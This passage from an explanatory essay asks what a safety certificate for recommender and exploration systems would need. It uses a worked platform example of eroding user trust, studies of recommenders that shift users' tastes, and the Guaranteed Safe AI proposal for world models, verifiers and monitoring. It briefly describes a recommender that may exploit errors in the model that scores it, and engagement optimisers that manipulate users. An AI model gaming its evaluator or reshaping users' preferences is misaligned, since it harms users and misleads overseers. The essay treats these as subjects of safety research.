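| Periods with the new page | Users who still trust the site | Budget per user | What the old page would now earn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 77% | +0.64 | 0.455 |
| 10 | 60% | +1.03 | 0.420 |
| 20 | 36% | +1.28 | 0.372 |
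| 50 | 8% | −0.07 | 0.315 |

After ten periods, the budget would cover more than two periods without any clicks. Suppose Zonlex then notices the loss of trust and returns to the old page for good. The old page earns about 0.42, which is 0.03 below the floor, so each period on it reduces the budget, and Zonlex falls below the floor in the 34th period after the return.

With the fallback, the floor breaks in period 44. It would have held until period 50 if Zonlex had kept the misleading page, because that page also earns more from people who have lost trust. A manager who watched only the floor would have a reason to keep the page that causes the damage.

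Conservative UCB wouldn't record the decline, because it takes the old page's click rate as known. It would add 0.05 to its budget for each fallback period while the true budget lost 0.03. When clicks fell below the floor, the algorithm's records would show a surplus of about 2.7 clicks per user.

The real safe set has to include trust. The old page can stay at or above the 0.45 floor indefinitely only while at least 75% of users trust the site, since $0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.75 = 0.45$. The new page takes the share below 75% in its sixth period, but the budget keeps growing for another 14 periods. If Zonlex could tell which users had lost trust, it could show them the new page and everyone else the old one. It could then recover from eight periods of the new page instead of five, but it would be protecting the account by misleading users it had already misled.

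### When the baseline takes time to work again

*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* studies systems whose actions change later states, and notes that playing the baseline "may not immediately" rebuild the budget. A small change to the example shows the delay. Suppose that under the old page, 2% of the users who have lost trust regain it in each period. If Zonlex falls back to the old page after ten periods, the floor holds, but the budget keeps shrinking for another 24 periods, from 1.03 to about 0.68, before it starts to grow.

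The budget lasts only because people regain trust fast enough. If about 0.7% of them do so per period, it barely lasts, and at 0.6% it runs out. A two-week test is unlikely to distinguish those two rates.

The paper's algorithm, CUCRL2, keeps a range of plausible models of how actions change the state. It estimates each policy's reward under the worst of these models, subtracts an allowance for the time the policy takes to settle after a switch, and explores only if the floor would still hold. This requires more time with the baseline. The number of baseline plays can grow with the square root of the run's length, whereas in an ordinary conservative bandit it hardly depends on the length.

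The guarantee assumes that every policy eventually leads from any state to any other, so no damage is permanent. The original trust example breaks this assumption. The algorithm also has to observe the state, and a platform can observe users' clicks but not their trust.

In the paper's main experiment, a simulated shop decides how many items to reorder. CUCRL2 never fell below the floor, while an unconstrained algorithm was below it for much of the first 15,000 steps. But a shop can recover from a bad order by restocking, so this experiment doesn't test lasting harm.

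The problem gets much easier if the system regularly returns to the same starting state, because the baseline works again after each reset. Advertising comes fairly close, since many advertisers get a fresh budget every morning, which makes a daily floor like the one in Alibaba's bidding system easier to defend. But shoppers who lose trust in a site don't regain it just because a new day begins.

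### Recommenders that change what people want

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studied another part of the user's condition, taste, by simulating users whose preferences changed in response to what a recommender showed them. A recommender that maximised long-run engagement moved users' tastes from where they began towards one region, where users were more predictable and so easier to engage. A recommender that optimised only for the next choice did the same to a lesser degree.

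The team scored users' choices against their tastes at that moment, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with a random feed. They then trained a third recommender to do well on all three scores.

| Recommender | Score by current tastes | By original tastes | By tastes after a random feed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
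| Long-run, trained on all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender had the best engagement score, but its users got essentially nothing of value as judged by their original tastes. The third recommender avoided most of this harm. It lost almost 30% of engagement, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight.

A real company can't observe tastes directly, so the team also trained a model to infer them from 7,500 simulated histories of what users saw and chose. The model ranked the recommenders in the right order but made the harmful ones look better than they were. It gave one recommender a combined score of 7.2 when the true score was 3.4, so that recommender would have wrongly met a pass mark of 7. The team had trained it inside the model, so it may have learned to exploit the model's errors. A correct ranking is enough to choose the less harmful of two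 systems, but a certificate also requires accurate scores.

The random feed is also a questionable standard. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) objects that people welcome some changes in their tastes. For example, someone may want to learn to enjoy opera. The paper argues that only meta-preferences, meaning preferences about which preferences to have, can separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones. This seems right, but the company would have to ask users about their meta-preferences before the change as well as after it, because someone whom a recommender has drawn into conspiracy videos may afterwards be glad of it.

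These users were all simulated, and the researchers chose conditions in which manipulation would benefit the system. They wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much such harmful influence occurs in practice. The experiments that gave real Bing and Facebook users lower-quality content support the weaker claim that a system can change how its users later respond to it. Neither result concerns what people wanted, so the experiments are better evidence for something like the trust example than for recommenders that reshape tastes.

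### Predictions that change what they predict

Checking whether predictions stay accurate may not catch such changes, because a prediction can become accurate by changing the person. Suppose a news site predicts the share of sport a reader wants, $\theta$, and gives sport that share of the feed. After a month, the reader's actual interest is $0.1 + 0.8\,\theta$. A reader who starts at 30% moves to 34%. The site retrains and shows 34% sport, and the reader moves to about 37%. After a year, the site predicts 49%, which is 19 points above the reader's original interest, and its error has shrunk every month, from four percentage points to less than one.

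*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of systems that predict the consequences of actions, argues that predictive accuracy alone does not show that such a model is safe.

Deploying a system can also invalidate safety evidence that was sound when it was collected. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car with a long record of safe test miles. If human drivers get used to such cars and begin to drive more aggressively around them, the record no longer shows how safe the car is.

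### What holdouts, retraining and limits on drift can do

Retraining on fresh data is the weakest of the platforms' replies to these problems, at least in the trust example. The new page gets 20% more clicks than the old one from both high-trust and low-trust users, so it gets 20% more from any mix of the two. It therefore does better in every new comparison on current users, even as clicks fall towards 0.36 per user, 28% below where they started.

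A control group that never sees the new page works much better, provided the company compares the groups while both are on the old page. During the trial, the treatment group earns more than the control group for the first 11 periods. But if Zonlex puts both groups on the old page after ten periods, the treatment group earns 0.42 and the control group 0.50. With 1,000 users in each group, that gap is too large to be explained by chance. After a single period of the new page, the same check would need about 31,000 users in each group, because the gap would be only 0.01. A survey could be faster still. If people answered accurately, surveying 1,000 users in each group after one period would find about 50 more people who had lost trust in the treatment group than in the control group.

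The company can also limit how much users' behaviour changes by limiting how long it runs the new page. If it can establish a maximum rate at which the new page reduces trust, it can calculate how long to run it before the old page stops being a safe fallback.

| Most users who could lose trust in one period | Periods before the fallback stops working |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 28 |
| 5% | 5 |
| 10% | 2 |
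| 30% | 0 |

If Zonlex has no idea of the rate, it can instead limit who sees new pages. Suppose only a fixed 10% of users ever see them. Even if all of those users leave for good, the old page still earns 0.45 per original user from the other 90%. The 10% have to be the same people every time, because if Zonlex drew a new 10% in each period, 65% of its users would have seen a new page after ten periods. This cap needs no model of trust, but it assumes that people in the trial don't affect everyone else. It also puts the whole risk on one group, who should at least know about it.

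### Five things a certificate needs

A certificate that users will be safe would need the following.

1. A measure of harm, with a limit. In the trust example, the floor held for 43 periods although 40% of users had lost trust by the tenth.
2. A model of how users change, both under the new system and after the company withdraws it.
3. A bound on the model's error. The difference between 0.6% and 0.7% of users recovering decided whether the floor held.
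4. A fallback that still works on the people who have been through the experiment.
5. A period for which all of this holds.

Dalrymple and colleagues ask for something similar from any AI system that could do serious damage. They want a specification of which effects are acceptable, a world model that predicts the system's effects, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the world model. The world model has to cover every future effect that bears on the specification. They grade verifiers from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a sound limit on the probability of failure, with a proof that people can read and check).

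Conservative UCB does well on that last scale, since its proof is short and limits the probability of failure. It does worse on the others, because its world model is just the assumption that each option has a fixed average reward, and its specification covers only the reward. Better proofs would do little to fix either weakness.

The hard part of certifying safety over user behaviour is modelling the users. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that a model used for safety must include the human social world, because AI systems affect it as much as the physical one. One method that Schoellig and colleagues describe calculates the largest possible safe set on a grid, whose size grows exponentially with the number of variables. At 100 values per variable, a grid for trust alone has 100 points, while a grid for six variables such as trust, habit and mood has a trillion, and someone would also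 have to measure all six.

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behavior can be highly accurate and easy to interpret. They propose a model that allows a set of possible behaviors for each person, and a proof that holds for all of them. In the trust example, this means assuming that up to 10% of users might lose trust in a period, without estimating the actual figure.

Critics doubt that this works for people. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the approach only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the model needn't be exact as long as its ranges contain the truth. A commenter on that piece asked how anyone would construct such a range for human psychology.

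A drift range wide enough to be safe from error is easy to write down, but the table of drift limits shows that a 30% range permits no exploration. A useful range has to be narrow, and justifying a narrow range requires evidence about how users behave. Ammann is right that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world and that an explicit model at least exposes them. That is a good reason to write the model down, but a narrow range would still need evidence to support it.

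Her reply also describes a less demanding design. The company would look a couple of steps ahead, check only that the baseline could still recover the system, and switch back while it still could. Zonlex would have to stop after five periods, because a sixth would take trust below 75%. It would need a usable estimate of trust in every period, but that is far easier than predicting trust years ahead.

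The period matters because errors in the model accumulate. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong at each step, a proven guarantee over $n$ steps holds in reality with a probability of at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With a 0.1% chance of error per day, the bound is 98.6% for two weeks but only 69% for a year. They suggest approving a system for a limited time, after which it shuts down or returns to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. They also want monitoring for signs that the model is wrong. Monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the model and monitoring is how the company finds out that the model has failed. This answers a commenter on Ammann's post who liked monitoring but thought it pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee.

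Work on such guarantees has so far concentrated on machines and software. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes world models with formal guarantees as still challenging to construct. The eight examples in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* include a household robot and a medical adviser but no recommender. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a program on this approach, and Ammann's May 2026 plan for the program, *Safeguarded AI*, makes cybersecurity the initial focus. The reasons the program's then director gave in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) included the need to have an impact sooner and the faster feedback in information technology, so the choice isn't evidence that modeling people has failed.

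The plan also mentions specifications that limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. For a platform, doing nothing usually means keeping the current system, so such a limit, like a floor set by the baseline, would not count harm that the current system already causes.

The methods that platforms use supply some of the five items.

| Method | Measure of harm | Model of how users change | Bound on error | Fallback | Period |
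| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conservative bandit | Only lost reward | None | Yes, if average rewards are fixed | Assumed to work | The whole run |
| SORL (ad bidding) | Advertisers' lost value | None for shoppers | Rests on constants that engineers estimate | Current policy | One day |
| ACT (video ranking) | Chosen secondary metrics | None | None | New weights from the next search | Until the next search, for example a day |
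| A/B test with a non-inferiority margin | Whatever the guardrail records | None | Chance error only | Old version, seldom checked on exposed users | The test |
| ESGuard (driver bonuses) | Lost trips in long-wait zones | None beyond the same half-hour | Chance and some bias | Current system | Half an hour |
| Long holdout | Whatever the company records | Observes change, doesn't predict it | Chance error only | Can be checked by switching users back | Often 6–12 months |

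No method in the table predicts how users will change, but a platform could build a modest certificate without such a prediction. The platform would expose a fixed group of users who had agreed to it, say 10%, to the new system. It would ask them and a control group about the harm in question, and regularly return some of them to the old system to see whether it still worked for them. The certificate would expire after a few weeks unless these checks found no problems, and each larger group would need a new one.
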